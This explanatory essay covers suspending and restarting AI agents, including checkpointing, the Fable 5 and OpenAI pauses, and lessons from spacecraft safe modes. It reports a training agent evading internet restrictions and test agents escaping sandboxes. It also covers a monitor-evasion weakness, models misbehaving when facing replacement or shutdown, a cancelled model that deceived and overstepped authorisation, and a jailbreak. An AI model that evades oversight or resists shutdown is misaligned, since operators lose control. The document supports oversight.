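McEachran cites a July 2026 report by the software company Kiteworks, which surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most from a halt because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He recommends listing every process that relies on an AI model, along with the model's provider and the data and systems connected to it. Both companies sell security software,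 but the advice is easy to follow, and a hospital can't plan a handover without such a list.

Preparation by individual users works less well when a very popular model stops for everyone. Suppose that the model handles 40% of all AI work, and that its competitors handle the other 60% using 80% of their computing capacity. At full capacity, the competitors could handle 75% (60 / 0.8), an increase of only 15 percentage points. That would leave more than 60% of the displaced work without a provider. Barlet's advice to have alternative models available would then help only the customers who switched first, unless providers had agreed in advance to give hospitals and other essential services priority.

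## Suspending an AI system and preserving it for restart

Halting the hospital's scheduling agent is less disruptive if it can later resume where it left off. Its operators therefore need to save everything it needs to resume, and much of what makes a restart safe happens before the agent stops.

### The steps of an orderly suspension

Suppose the finance director wants to suspend the invoice agent for two weeks while auditors look into a supplier. Her staff could do it in six steps:

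1. Block new actions. A gateway refuses any new payment or email from the agent, but replies to earlier requests can still come in.
2. Settle or record pending actions. Staff wait a few minutes for the bank's replies and mark any payment without one as "unknown", along with its reference number.
3. Save a checkpoint. Engineers freeze the agent's program before copying its memory and files. If the agent kept writing during the copying, the checkpoint might contain a new ledger and an old list of tasks.
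4. Revoke the credentials. The checkpoint should list the credentials the agent held but not contain them, so that a thief who copies it cannot log in to the bank.
5. Seal the logs, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
6. Confirm that nothing is running, and check again after the next scheduled run.

This order works when the suspension can wait a few minutes. If the agent is sending money to a fraudster, the company should revoke the bank credential first, even though that will leave more "unknown" payments to trace.

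Software can seal a log by giving each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. If the company gives the last fingerprint to its auditors on the day of the suspension, they can later recalculate the chain and check whether it ends in the same fingerprint. Write-once storage, which does not allow edits, is another option. OpenAI recommends it for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Neither method corrects false entries that the agent made before the log was sealed, so the agent should not keep the only record of its own actions.

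### What to save

| System | What the operator has to save |
|---|---|
| A bare model | The weights, the network's design, the software that converts text into tokens, and any safety filters that ran alongside the model |
| A model in training | All of the above, plus the training program's internal state and its place in the training data |
| A long-running agent | Its instructions, notes, files and session log, the status of each unfinished task, its timers, and the exact versions of its model and tools |
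| A team of agents | All of this for every agent, plus shared files, the division of tasks, and messages that one agent has sent and another has not yet read |

Storing a model is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte. To continue training, the developer also needs a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages for it, which typically add 12 bytes per parameter. That brings the total to 14 terabytes, or $280 a month. Keeping the model ready for customers costs far more because that requires servers.

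The company with the invoice agent cannot save the model's weights because they belong to the provider. If the provider retires the model during a long suspension, the company will have to restart the agent with a different model, which may interpret the agent's notes and tasks differently.

### Two agents and one message

Saving a team of agents is harder, because their checkpoints have to be consistent with one another. For example, one agent might check invoices while another pays them. Ten seconds after 2 p.m., the checker sends the instruction "pay invoice 212". The payer receives it two seconds later and pays at once.

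If engineers save and halt the payer at 11 seconds past, before the message arrives, and the checker at 15 seconds past, the supplier won't get paid. After the restart, the checker's records will show that it passed the invoice on, but the payer will have no record of it.

They can also cause the payment to be made twice. Suppose they copy the checker's state at 5 seconds past but leave it running, so it still sends the instruction. They then save the payer's state at 15 seconds past, after it has paid. When the team restarts from these saved states, the checker has no record of sending the instruction, so it sends it again and the payer pays a second time.

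The simplest solution is to block new messages, wait for all the earlier ones to arrive, and then save both agents. This fails if one agent has frozen and cannot take its messages. In 1985 the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method that saves a consistent picture while the programs keep running. Applied to the two agents, it works like this:

1. The software around the checker saves the checker's state and immediately sends the payer a marker.
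2. Messages arrive in the order in which the checker sent them, so anything it sent before the save reaches the payer ahead of the marker.
3. When the marker arrives, the payer's software saves the payer's state and sends a marker back.
4. The checker's software records any message that arrives from the payer between the checker's own save and the returning marker, and stores it as a message in transit.

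The two checkpoints now match each other, but they may not match the bank's records. If the agents ran for another minute after the save, they will submit that minute's payments again when restarted. The bank cannot go back to an earlier state, so the company still depends on unique payment references to prevent duplicates.

### Hazards of a restart

A checkpoint can preserve the fault that made the suspension necessary. If a forged email led the invoice agent to write a note approving an invented supplier, that note will still be there after the restart. Engineers can test a repair by sending the same email to a restored copy connected to a fake bank. Similarly, after several incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a long-running model, it built new evaluations based on those incidents.

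The restored agent's information will also be out of date. During a two-week suspension, clerks may have paid 60 invoices by hand and a supplier may have changed banks. The agent might still read in its last note that it is Friday afternoon. Staff should give it the current date and update its ledger from the bank's records before letting it pay anyone.

Old instructions can also run again after a restart. A manager's order to "pay everything due this week" means something different two weeks later, and a timer that missed two payment runs may start both at once. Expiry dates on instructions would prevent some of these errors, and a person can reapprove the instructions that have not expired.

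If the agent's memory is corrupt, the company needs to restore a checkpoint from before the corruption. With 52 weekly checkpoints, engineers can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad checkpoint, and repeat. They need at most six tests, as long as the fault stays in every later checkpoint and the test reliably reveals it. Restoring the earlier checkpoint loses the useful notes the agent has made since, although staff can check those and copy them over.

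Restarting in stages limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The invoice agent could spend its first week drafting payments for a clerk to send, then send payments itself up to a small daily limit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI similarly restored a more limited way for models to run code after the Hugging Face incident, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

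### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order led to the suspension of a widely available model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including users the order did not cover.

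The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Ma (2026) reports that the head of a cybersecurity company who saw the research also said it was not geared toward offensive purposes. This suggests the danger was much smaller than the order implied. Anthropic had a product to defend, but outsiders can test its claim about other models.

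The government made one exception before the suspension ended, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could choose who received it.

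The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It describes these as commitments, not conditions of the restart. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when such a finding requires action. Without one, a developer cannot know in advance what it must show to end a suspension.

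Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests the classifier blocks. An agent restored from an early June checkpoint would have had the same notes and tasks, but the model might now decline some of the steps.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI paused training after an incident that did little direct harm. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a blogger and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The chatbot told it that the capital of France is Paris, and the agent then sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

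OpenAI had argued that the training was safe because the model could not reach the live internet, and because monitoring would detect it if it did. The incident showed that the model could reach the internet. Monitoring did detect it, flagging the agent after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had not rated all of them as seriously as expected, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

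The run also failed to halt automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff halted it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. These did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it cancelled that month for other reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Customers could apparently keep using OpenAI's released models during the pause, since the work it later resumed was training and internal inference. The pause also had to allow some tests, because OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems.

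The company had set two conditions for resuming: it had to confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own systems to look for others. The agents in these tests found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. After making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, OpenAI restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It kept the live internet off limits.

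The tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without OpenAI's monitors noticing, according to a company statement quoted by The Tribune. There could still be routes that are difficult to use or that monitoring would catch. In a separate review, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but had told this to the reviewers, who had not verified the repairs.

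OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Instead, it planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. This is a cautious way to deal with a suspect checkpoint, because a model that has learned to get around restrictions may keep trying to do so after engineers have fixed the flaw it used.

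### Who should approve a restart

OpenAI set the conditions for its September restart and judged for itself whether it had met them. For Fable 5, a government agency made the decision and government researchers tested the new safeguards. The second check was more independent, but it had no published standard. It would be better to publish the conditions in advance and have an outside body check that the operator has met them.

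Other industries set out the evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People can check each assumption in the argument, which makes it easier to see when a suspension is necessary. The safety case also provides a clear test for restarting the system, which is whether the failed assumption is true again or the argument holds without it.

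On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI published guidelines that call for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

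1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it, and the first team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
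5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes an unsafe restart less likely but can delay a safe one. Suppose three reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting an unsafe restart and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, at least one will veto an unsafe restart 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and at least one will block a safe restart 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). This is a good trade when delay does little harm. The dissent report matters because, in practice, the reviewers all read the same document and may all miss the same mistake.

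The reviewers also work for the company that loses money while the system is suspended. Making senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case, as the guidelines propose, gives them a reason to be careful but does not make them independent. OpenAI was still introducing these rules at the end of September, just before it restarted. The rules cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the idea to deployment by requiring a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

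The company with the invoice agent needs much less. The finance director needs the payments to resume, so an internal auditor should have to approve the restart. The auditor should see an explanation of how the invented supplier got into the agent's notes, a test in which the forged email no longer works, and a ledger that matches the bank's records. The engineers should also test the stop again, because their repairs may have changed it.

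### The case for stasis only

People can undo a mistaken stop if it only suspends the AI system and preserves its weights. Anthropic was able to bring Fable 5 back within a day of the government's decision because it still had the weights. If an order had required the company to delete them on 12 June, the later finding that weaker models could do the same things would have come too late to restore the model.

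A reversible stop also requires less evidence than a permanent one. Under the earlier decision rule, a $200 suspension that could prevent a $20,000 fraud is justified if there is a 1% chance that the fraud is real. If the only option is to delete the invoice agent, and that would also destroy a year of notes that would cost $15,000 to rebuild, the threshold rises to about 76%. A finance director in that position will wait much longer before stopping the agent.

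Preservation also protects evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers should look for the cause of serious misbehaviour through experiments. One such experiment is resampling, in which they run the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. They cannot do this with logs alone. If the bad behaviour appears in one run in 50, researchers may need hundreds of runs to find out which instruction makes it more likely.

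Preserving an AI system may also benefit the system itself. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman suggest permanently storing enough information to reconstruct at least some advanced AI systems, because they may have morally important interests. If later generations conclude that those systems had such interests, they could revive the systems and give them better lives. Nobody has to settle the question now, and storage is so cheap that even a small chance of such interests may justify it.

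Anthropic adopted part of this idea in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models, without promising to act on those preferences.

If an AI system has interests, saving its weights may not preserve the thing that has them. One stored copy may be enough if the interests belong to the model. But if they belong to a particular agent with a year of notes and unfinished work, restarting the same weights without its memory would create something more like a twin. Saving every agent's memory would take more storage, and it would raise privacy problems because the notes contain other people's emails and bank details.

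### Does a promise of preservation reduce resistance?

Anthropic gave safety as one reason for its commitment to preservation. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to avoid it. If the prospect of permanent loss contributes to this behavior, a credible promise of preservation might reduce it.

How much the prospect of a restart helps depends on why the agent resists being halted. Take the earlier agent that earns 100 points for finishing a job and faces a 10% chance of a halt. Disabling the switch loses it one point, so it earns 99. If it leaves the switch alone and has a chance r of resuming and finishing after a halt, it earns 90 + 10r on average. Leaving the switch alone is therefore the better choice only if the agent expects r to be above 0.9. Merely archiving its weights would make no difference, because the job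 would remain unfinished.

An agent that imitates stories about threatened machines might respond differently to suspension than to deletion, since "suspended" sounds less final than "deleted". In a study of 17 models by Knecht and colleagues, agents interfered less when a shutdown was easier to reverse, which partly supports this. But they were interfering with another agent's shutdown, so the result may not apply to their own.

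Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving many copies of an agent the same task and telling one group that a halt means deletion, another that the company will archive the weights, and a third that the agent will resume the task on Monday. If only the third group resisted less, the unfinished task would be the more likely cause of the resistance. Until such tests show a large effect, operators should value preservation for its other benefits and ensure that the agent cannot access the switch.

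### The case for deletion

Weights can be stolen for as long as they are stored. If the chance of a successful theft is 0.5% each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years is almost 10%. A company that goes bankrupt may also sell its archive or stop paying the people who guard it.

The owner may also be tempted to restart the model, because a suspended system is an expensive asset that earns nothing, and the people who remember why it was dangerous may leave. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, but thezvi quotes the Journal's report that the company hopes to train future models from the same base. Reusing the base is reasonable if the problems came from later training, but if they came from the base itself, the new models would inherit them.

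Deletion may be the better choice for a system whose main use is to cause mass harm, such as a model trained to design biological weapons, because the evidence in its weights may not justify the risk that someone steals them. A court might also order a developer to delete a model that reveals private medical records. In both cases, deletion works only if it covers every copy.

Encryption can reduce the risk without destroying the system. The developer encrypts the stored weights and divides the key among several organisations, so that a thief who takes the file cannot run the model and the developer cannot restart it alone. If the organisations later decide to delete the system, they can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Any copies made before the encryption would still work.

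Most arguments for deletion do not require it to happen in an emergency. A model on a disconnected, encrypted disk does no harm while people decide what to do with it, and they will know more in six months than on the first night. The emergency switch can therefore be limited to suspending and preserving the system, in line with the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights, while a slower procedure handles deletion. The main exception is when the operator is about to lose control of the storage, for instance because intruders are already copying the files. Destroying the encryption key might stop the theft, but suspension would not.

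## Stopping systems on missions far from human reach

An operator can send an engineer to a data centre if a restart goes wrong, but not to a spacecraft near Saturn. Space agencies have run distant spacecraft for decades and have had to decide in advance what each one should do when something fails and people cannot help in time. Most of these spacecraft follow fixed lists of commands, so their records are weak evidence of whether an AI agent would resist a stop. They are much better evidence of how a stop or suspension can fail when the operator is far away.

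### Whether a long mission needs an off switch

Faults accumulate on a long mission. Parts wear out, cosmic rays upset the electronics, and controllers send up commands and software that contain mistakes. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes all of these hazards at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). An AI agent would add others, such as a misleading note in its own memory. Designers cannot foresee every fault, and if nobody can interrupt the system, an unforeseen one may ruin the mission or go on doing harm until the mission ends. On this argument, nobody should rely on a system for a long mission unless it has an off switch.

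An off switch can also ruin a mission. It may trigger when nothing is wrong, or an attacker may gain control of it. A false stop on Earth usually wastes some time and money, but in space it can be permanent because no one can repair a machine that fails to restart.

A simple model can be used to compare these risks. Suppose that unforeseen faults would end a mission once every ten years on average if nobody intervened, and that a switch lets controllers halt and repair the system nine times out of ten. The switch also goes off by mistake once every two years, and some of these false stops end the mission. The chance of the mission surviving for a given time is e^(−rate × years), where the rate is the combined yearly rate of unrepaired faults and false stops that end the mission.

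| Design | Mission-ending failures per year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.1 | 37% |
| Switch, with 1% of false stops fatal | 0.015 | 86% |
| The same switch, with a 1% yearly chance that an attacker uses it to end the mission | 0.025 | 78% |
| Switch, with 20% of false stops fatal | 0.11 | 33% |

Leaving attacks aside, the switch is worth having as long as fewer than 18% of false stops are fatal. Mission length affects how much the choice of design matters, but not which design is best. The designs in the first two rows have a 90% and 99% chance of surviving one year, respectively.

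The argument for a switch therefore does not hold for every system. A simple machine that suffered a fatal fault on average once in 1,000 years would have a 99% chance of surviving ten years without a switch. The argument is much stronger for an AI agent, because nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to claim such a low fault rate. Even then, the argument supports only a switch that leaves the system able to restart.

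### Signal delay

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. Suppose an AI agent runs a drill on Mars and takes one action every second. If it makes a mistake when Mars is farthest away, the first sign of it reaches Earth 22 minutes later, and a stop order sent immediately takes another 22 minutes to reach the agent. By then the agent has taken 2,640 more actions. If people also needed an hour to raise the alarm and check it, which is what OpenAI's new procedure allows, the total would be 6,240 actions.

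Controllers are not always in contact with a spacecraft either. On the day in 2006 when NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor, the routine contact was due to last 13 minutes and the next came about two hours later, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007).

Controllers could avoid late stops by approving every action in advance, but with a 44-minute signal round trip, they could approve only about 32 actions a day if they took them one at a time. They could instead approve a whole day's plan and let the agent carry it out within set limits. This works for drilling at a planned site, but not for responding to a fault that develops in minutes.

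Morgan gives the example of Cassini, a spacecraft that orbited Saturn, where a message and its reply took about three hours. If a valve stuck open while the fuel tanks were being pressurised, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth, so the mechanism for stopping such a fault has to be on the spacecraft.

JPL divides the work between the spacecraft and the ground accordingly. Under JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide for designers, the spacecraft handles a fault itself only if controllers cannot practically do so or if the fault needs a response within two weeks. Controllers always diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal work. The software must not resume an ordinary task that it has stopped. An AI agent on Mars could follow the same rule and be stopped automatically on site but restarted only on orders from Earth.

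### Safe mode

Most spacecraft have a safe mode, a general-purpose response to trouble. The software stops the list of commands in progress and switches off everything inessential. It then turns the spacecraft to keep it from overheating or freezing, and sets up a basic radio link with Earth. Safe mode is a form of suspension, and JPL's guide requires the safe state to last at least two weeks.

Cassini entered safe mode six times between 1998 and 2010, or about once every two years:

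- Two entries resulted from operators' mistakes. In one, the commands they sent lacked a direction for the spacecraft to point in.
- Cosmic rays caused two more, by turning off a radio amplifier in 2007 and corrupting a command in 2010.
- A star sensor that was out of line with its twin caused one.
- An oversensitive setting in the steering software caused the other.

Morgan attributes none of Cassini's six stops to a worn-out part. Cassini recovered from all six, but that record shows only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 39% of such stops are fatal. With the figures in the invented example, that limit is too high to show that the switch is worth having.

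Very small disturbances can cause false alarms. When NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted and entered safe mode for the fifth time since launch, engineers thought a cosmic ray might have produced a false voltage reading lasting 9 microseconds, according to JPL's *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode*. Designers can make software wait for several abnormal readings in a row before it acts. JPL's guide also requires two independent detections where responding to a false alarm would have severe effects. Both precautions delay the response to a real fault, so they are better suited to a slow rise in temperature than to a burst tank.

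The harm a stop can do may also change during a mission. Cassini's controllers originally had two weeks to recover from safe mode, which was acceptable on the long flight to Saturn. Once the spacecraft was touring Saturn's moons, it needed three small course corrections on each orbit, and a two-week halt could have left it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a step that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began. This raised Cassini's data rate from 5 bits a second to 1,896, cutting the time needed to send a one-million-bit fault report from more than two days to about nine minutes.

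Stopping a system is sometimes more dangerous than letting it run with a fault. When a spacecraft fires its engine to enter orbit around a planet, halting the burn may send it past the planet for good. JPL's guide therefore prioritizes completing such a critical event over entering safe mode. Designers of AI agents may also need to list moments when an ordinary stop has to wait, such as the middle of a landing. People should finalize that list before the mission starts, because an agent that could add to it could postpone any stop.

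JPL's guide permits but does not require onboard fault protection to guard against sabotage or operator error. The stated reason is simpler development. Leaving out that protection is harder to justify for an AI agent. The software that triggers its safe mode would have to be inaccessible to the agent, and the radio would have to reject any stop or restart order that lacks a valid signature.

### Silence and the command-loss timer

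The invoice agent's payments stop if nobody renews its bank credential before it expires. Spacecraft also carry a timer that runs out when commands stop arriving, but this timer makes the spacecraft try to restore contact.

On Cassini, the process worked like this:

1. Each command from Earth reset the timer to several days, and it then counted down by the second.
2. If it reached zero, the software put the spacecraft into safe mode and pointed its main antenna at the Sun. Seen from Saturn, the Earth is never far from the Sun. The software then waited 15 hours for controllers to get through.
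3. If no command arrived, the software began swapping pieces of radio equipment for their backups. It waited five to seven hours after each group of changes, to give controllers time to try the new arrangement.
4. After nearly six days, it switched to the backup computer and began again.
5. When a command finally got through, the process ended and the spacecraft kept the arrangement that had worked.

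Spacecraft designers assume that if no commands arrive, the spacecraft can no longer receive them. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that other fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever, but the command-loss response continues until a command arrives. This makes sense because nobody can repair anything else without a working receiver. If the spacecraft shut down completely instead, one broken radio part would end the mission even if its backup worked.

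A spacecraft in this state has still stopped its ordinary work, so the two kinds of timer are more alike than they seem. An AI agent on a remote mission could likewise suspend its task when commands stop, while separate software keeps the power, heating and receiver on. That software should work through a fixed list of ways to restore contact, because an agent free to improvise might break into somebody else's radio relay. An agent that could reset the timer could also prevent the suspension.

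The timer also runs out if controllers forget to send a command or a ground station breaks down. Suppose controllers try to send one command a day and 5% of these attempts fail independently. The timer would run out about 18 times a year if it were set to do so after one missed day, but less than once in 400 years if it took four missed days in a row. In practice, it would run out more often than this, because a broken antenna on the ground can cause several failures in a row. The longer timer also leaves a real receiver failure untreated for four days.

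Automatic attempts to restore contact can work even with very old equipment. In October 2024, the fault protection on Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, apparently turned off the main transmitter and switched to a weaker one. The spacecraft had not used that transmitter since 1981, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA*. Engineers sent a command to check this on 22 October and re-established contact through the weaker transmitter two days later.

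Voyager 2 had a different safeguard against its controllers' mistakes. In 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. Universe Today reported that the spacecraft was programmed to correct its aim several times a year, with the next correction due on 15 October. As long as that routine worked, a wrong command could cut off contact for months but not permanently.

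### Galaxy 15 and the stop order that failed

Galaxy 15, a television satellite run by Intelsat, stopped responding to its controllers on 5 April 2010. Its communications equipment stayed on and could rebroadcast any signals it received in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares this to an open microphone. As the satellite drifted past others, it risked interfering with their broadcasts.

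Intelsat and the manufacturer sent the satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands over nearly four weeks without effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*. An attempt to force it to shut down also failed. If each command had independently had even a one in 10,000 chance of getting through, the chance of all 150,000 failing would have been about one in three million. The commands were failing for a shared reason, so sending more was unlikely to help.

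Intelsat moved its customers to another satellite, and a neighbouring operator planned to steer its own out of the way. The only remaining hope was that Galaxy 15 would run out of power. Without commands from the ground, the spinning wheels that kept it steady would eventually reach their limit, and its solar panels would turn away from the Sun. *Space Security 2011* (2011) reports that Intelsat first expected the satellite to lose its aim in late July or early August, but repeatedly revised that estimate.

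The satellite's battery ran down on 23 December, 262 days after the failure. The loss of power reset the command unit, and the satellite began to accept orders again. Engineers immediately put it into safe mode, according to SatNews' *Intelsat… Control Gained Of Galaxy 15* (2011). The power loss worked as both a kill switch and a repair, but nobody could cut the power when it was needed.

The cause was probably a combination of faults. USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* (2010) suggests that static electricity built up during modestly disturbed space weather and disrupted or damaged the electronics. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* reports that, after the recovery, an Intelsat vice president blamed a problem with the firmware (built-in software) of the system that handled commands. A discharge could have exposed a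 firmware fault that had been there since launch.

A timer could have stopped the satellite's transmissions by cutting power to its communications equipment after 14 days without a valid command. Instead, they continued for almost nine months. The timer would have needed its own circuit, because the same fault could have disabled a timer that ran on the command unit.

Galaxy 15 went back into service, then stopped responding again in August 2022. Intelsat regained control on 14 August through an alternative path but lost it the next day for unknown reasons, according to a filing quoted in *Intelsat’s Galaxy 15 goes rogue* (Forrester, 2022). This time the communications equipment was programmed to act if no command arrived by 31 August, Intelsat told the US regulator, as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). The programmed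 action was presumably to stop transmitting.

### Mars Global Surveyor and the unsafe safe mode

Galaxy 15 kept running because nobody could stop it. After ten years of operation, Mars Global Surveyor stopped itself in an unsafe way and failed as a result. NASA's review board traced the loss to a correction that controllers had made five months earlier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | Controllers updated the antenna's emergency pointing angle on two redundant control systems. They entered it with slightly different precision, which was harmless |
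| June 2006 | While correcting the difference, they wrote data to the wrong memory addresses. This removed the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction |
| 2 November 2006 | A command drove one panel against its physical stop. The software mistook this for a stuck panel and put the spacecraft into its emergency mode |
| The next few hours | In the emergency position, one battery faced the Sun and overheated. The power software mistook the heat for overcharging and stopped charging it |
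| Within about 12 hours | The other battery could not supply the spacecraft alone, and both ran down |

The June 2006 error was a common-cause failure whose two effects together ended the mission. It set off a false alarm, and it left the antenna pointing away from Earth in the emergency mode that followed. The board called the spacecraft's position in that mode thermally unsafe for the battery, and controllers could neither detect nor correct the danger.

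During the last contact, the spacecraft reported many alarms, but its data suggested that the panel was moving freely on backup equipment and did not show that the mission was in immediate danger. The team called in the right engineers at once. By the next contact, about two hours later, the normal signal had gone. Under JPL's guide, a safe state should last two weeks, but this one lasted about half a day.

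The error in the emergency settings was also a hidden failure, like an untested broken relay. Controllers could have found it after the June correction by reading back the spacecraft's memory and comparing it with the intended values, without putting the spacecraft into emergency mode. A company that suspends AI agents has similar settings, such as the address where a halted system sends its status, and should check them after every update.

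The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but the procedures were inadequate. NASA had also extended the mission four times and reduced its staff and budget. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It recommended periodic reviews of the spacecraft's settings. These reviews become more important as the people who chose the settings leave.

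### Rosetta's 31 months of hibernation

The European Space Agency (ESA) suspended its Rosetta probe for far longer and later revived it. The solar-powered probe's route to a comet took it so far from the Sun that its panels could not power all its systems. In mid-2011, controllers pointed the panels at the Sun, set the probe spinning once a minute to keep it stable, and then turned off everything except the computer and several heaters (ESA, *The most important alarm clock in the Solar System*, 2014).

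Spinning made Rosetta's suspended state unusually robust, because a spinning object in space keeps its direction without any help. By contrast, Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode relied on software to manage its batteries correctly, and a walking robot needs working motors to stay upright. However, Rosetta's receiver was off, so no stop order or correction could reach it for 31 months.

The restart also needed no command from Earth. At 10.00 GMT on 20 January 2014, timers on the probe started a sequence that warmed up its star sensors, stopped the spin, found Earth and turned on the transmitter. The probe was 807 million kilometres away, so the signal took 45 minutes to arrive. ESA expected it between 17.30 and 18.30 GMT, and it came at 18.18.

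The probe's signal came 18 minutes later than the controllers had hoped because its computer had rebooted at the start of the sequence. In *Rosetta*, Ferri (2016), who was then ESA's head of mission operations, calls them the longest 18 minutes of his professional life. The computer had also rebooted in 2012 because of a software problem, without anyone on Earth knowing. The wake-up timers evidently survived that reboot. If they had been stored only in the computer's working memory, the probe might never have woken.

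Rosetta restarted automatically in safe mode and waited for instructions, which restored contact without resuming the mission. Controllers had full control within hours but spent the next few months checking the spacecraft's equipment and switching on its instruments one at a time, according to ESA's *Rosetta wide awake as check-up continues* (2014). This gradual restart is a good model for restarting a long-suspended AI agent, whose information would also be out of date.

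Rosetta is evidence that a long suspension can work when engineers have years to plan it and can choose the moment. It is much weaker evidence about an emergency suspension, which may catch a system in an awkward position or with a low battery. ESA decided against a second hibernation. By autumn 2016 the probe was moving away from the Sun again and would have had to hibernate for longer and at a greater distance than before, with ageing equipment and little fuel. Controllers instead steered it onto the comet on 30 September, after commanding it to switch off on touchdown.

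### Rules for satellites and crews

Under US rules, satellites must be able to stop transmitting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* (2014) requires devices that "will ensure definite cessation of emissions" and gives battery life, timers and ground command as examples. This wording was still in force in early 2026.

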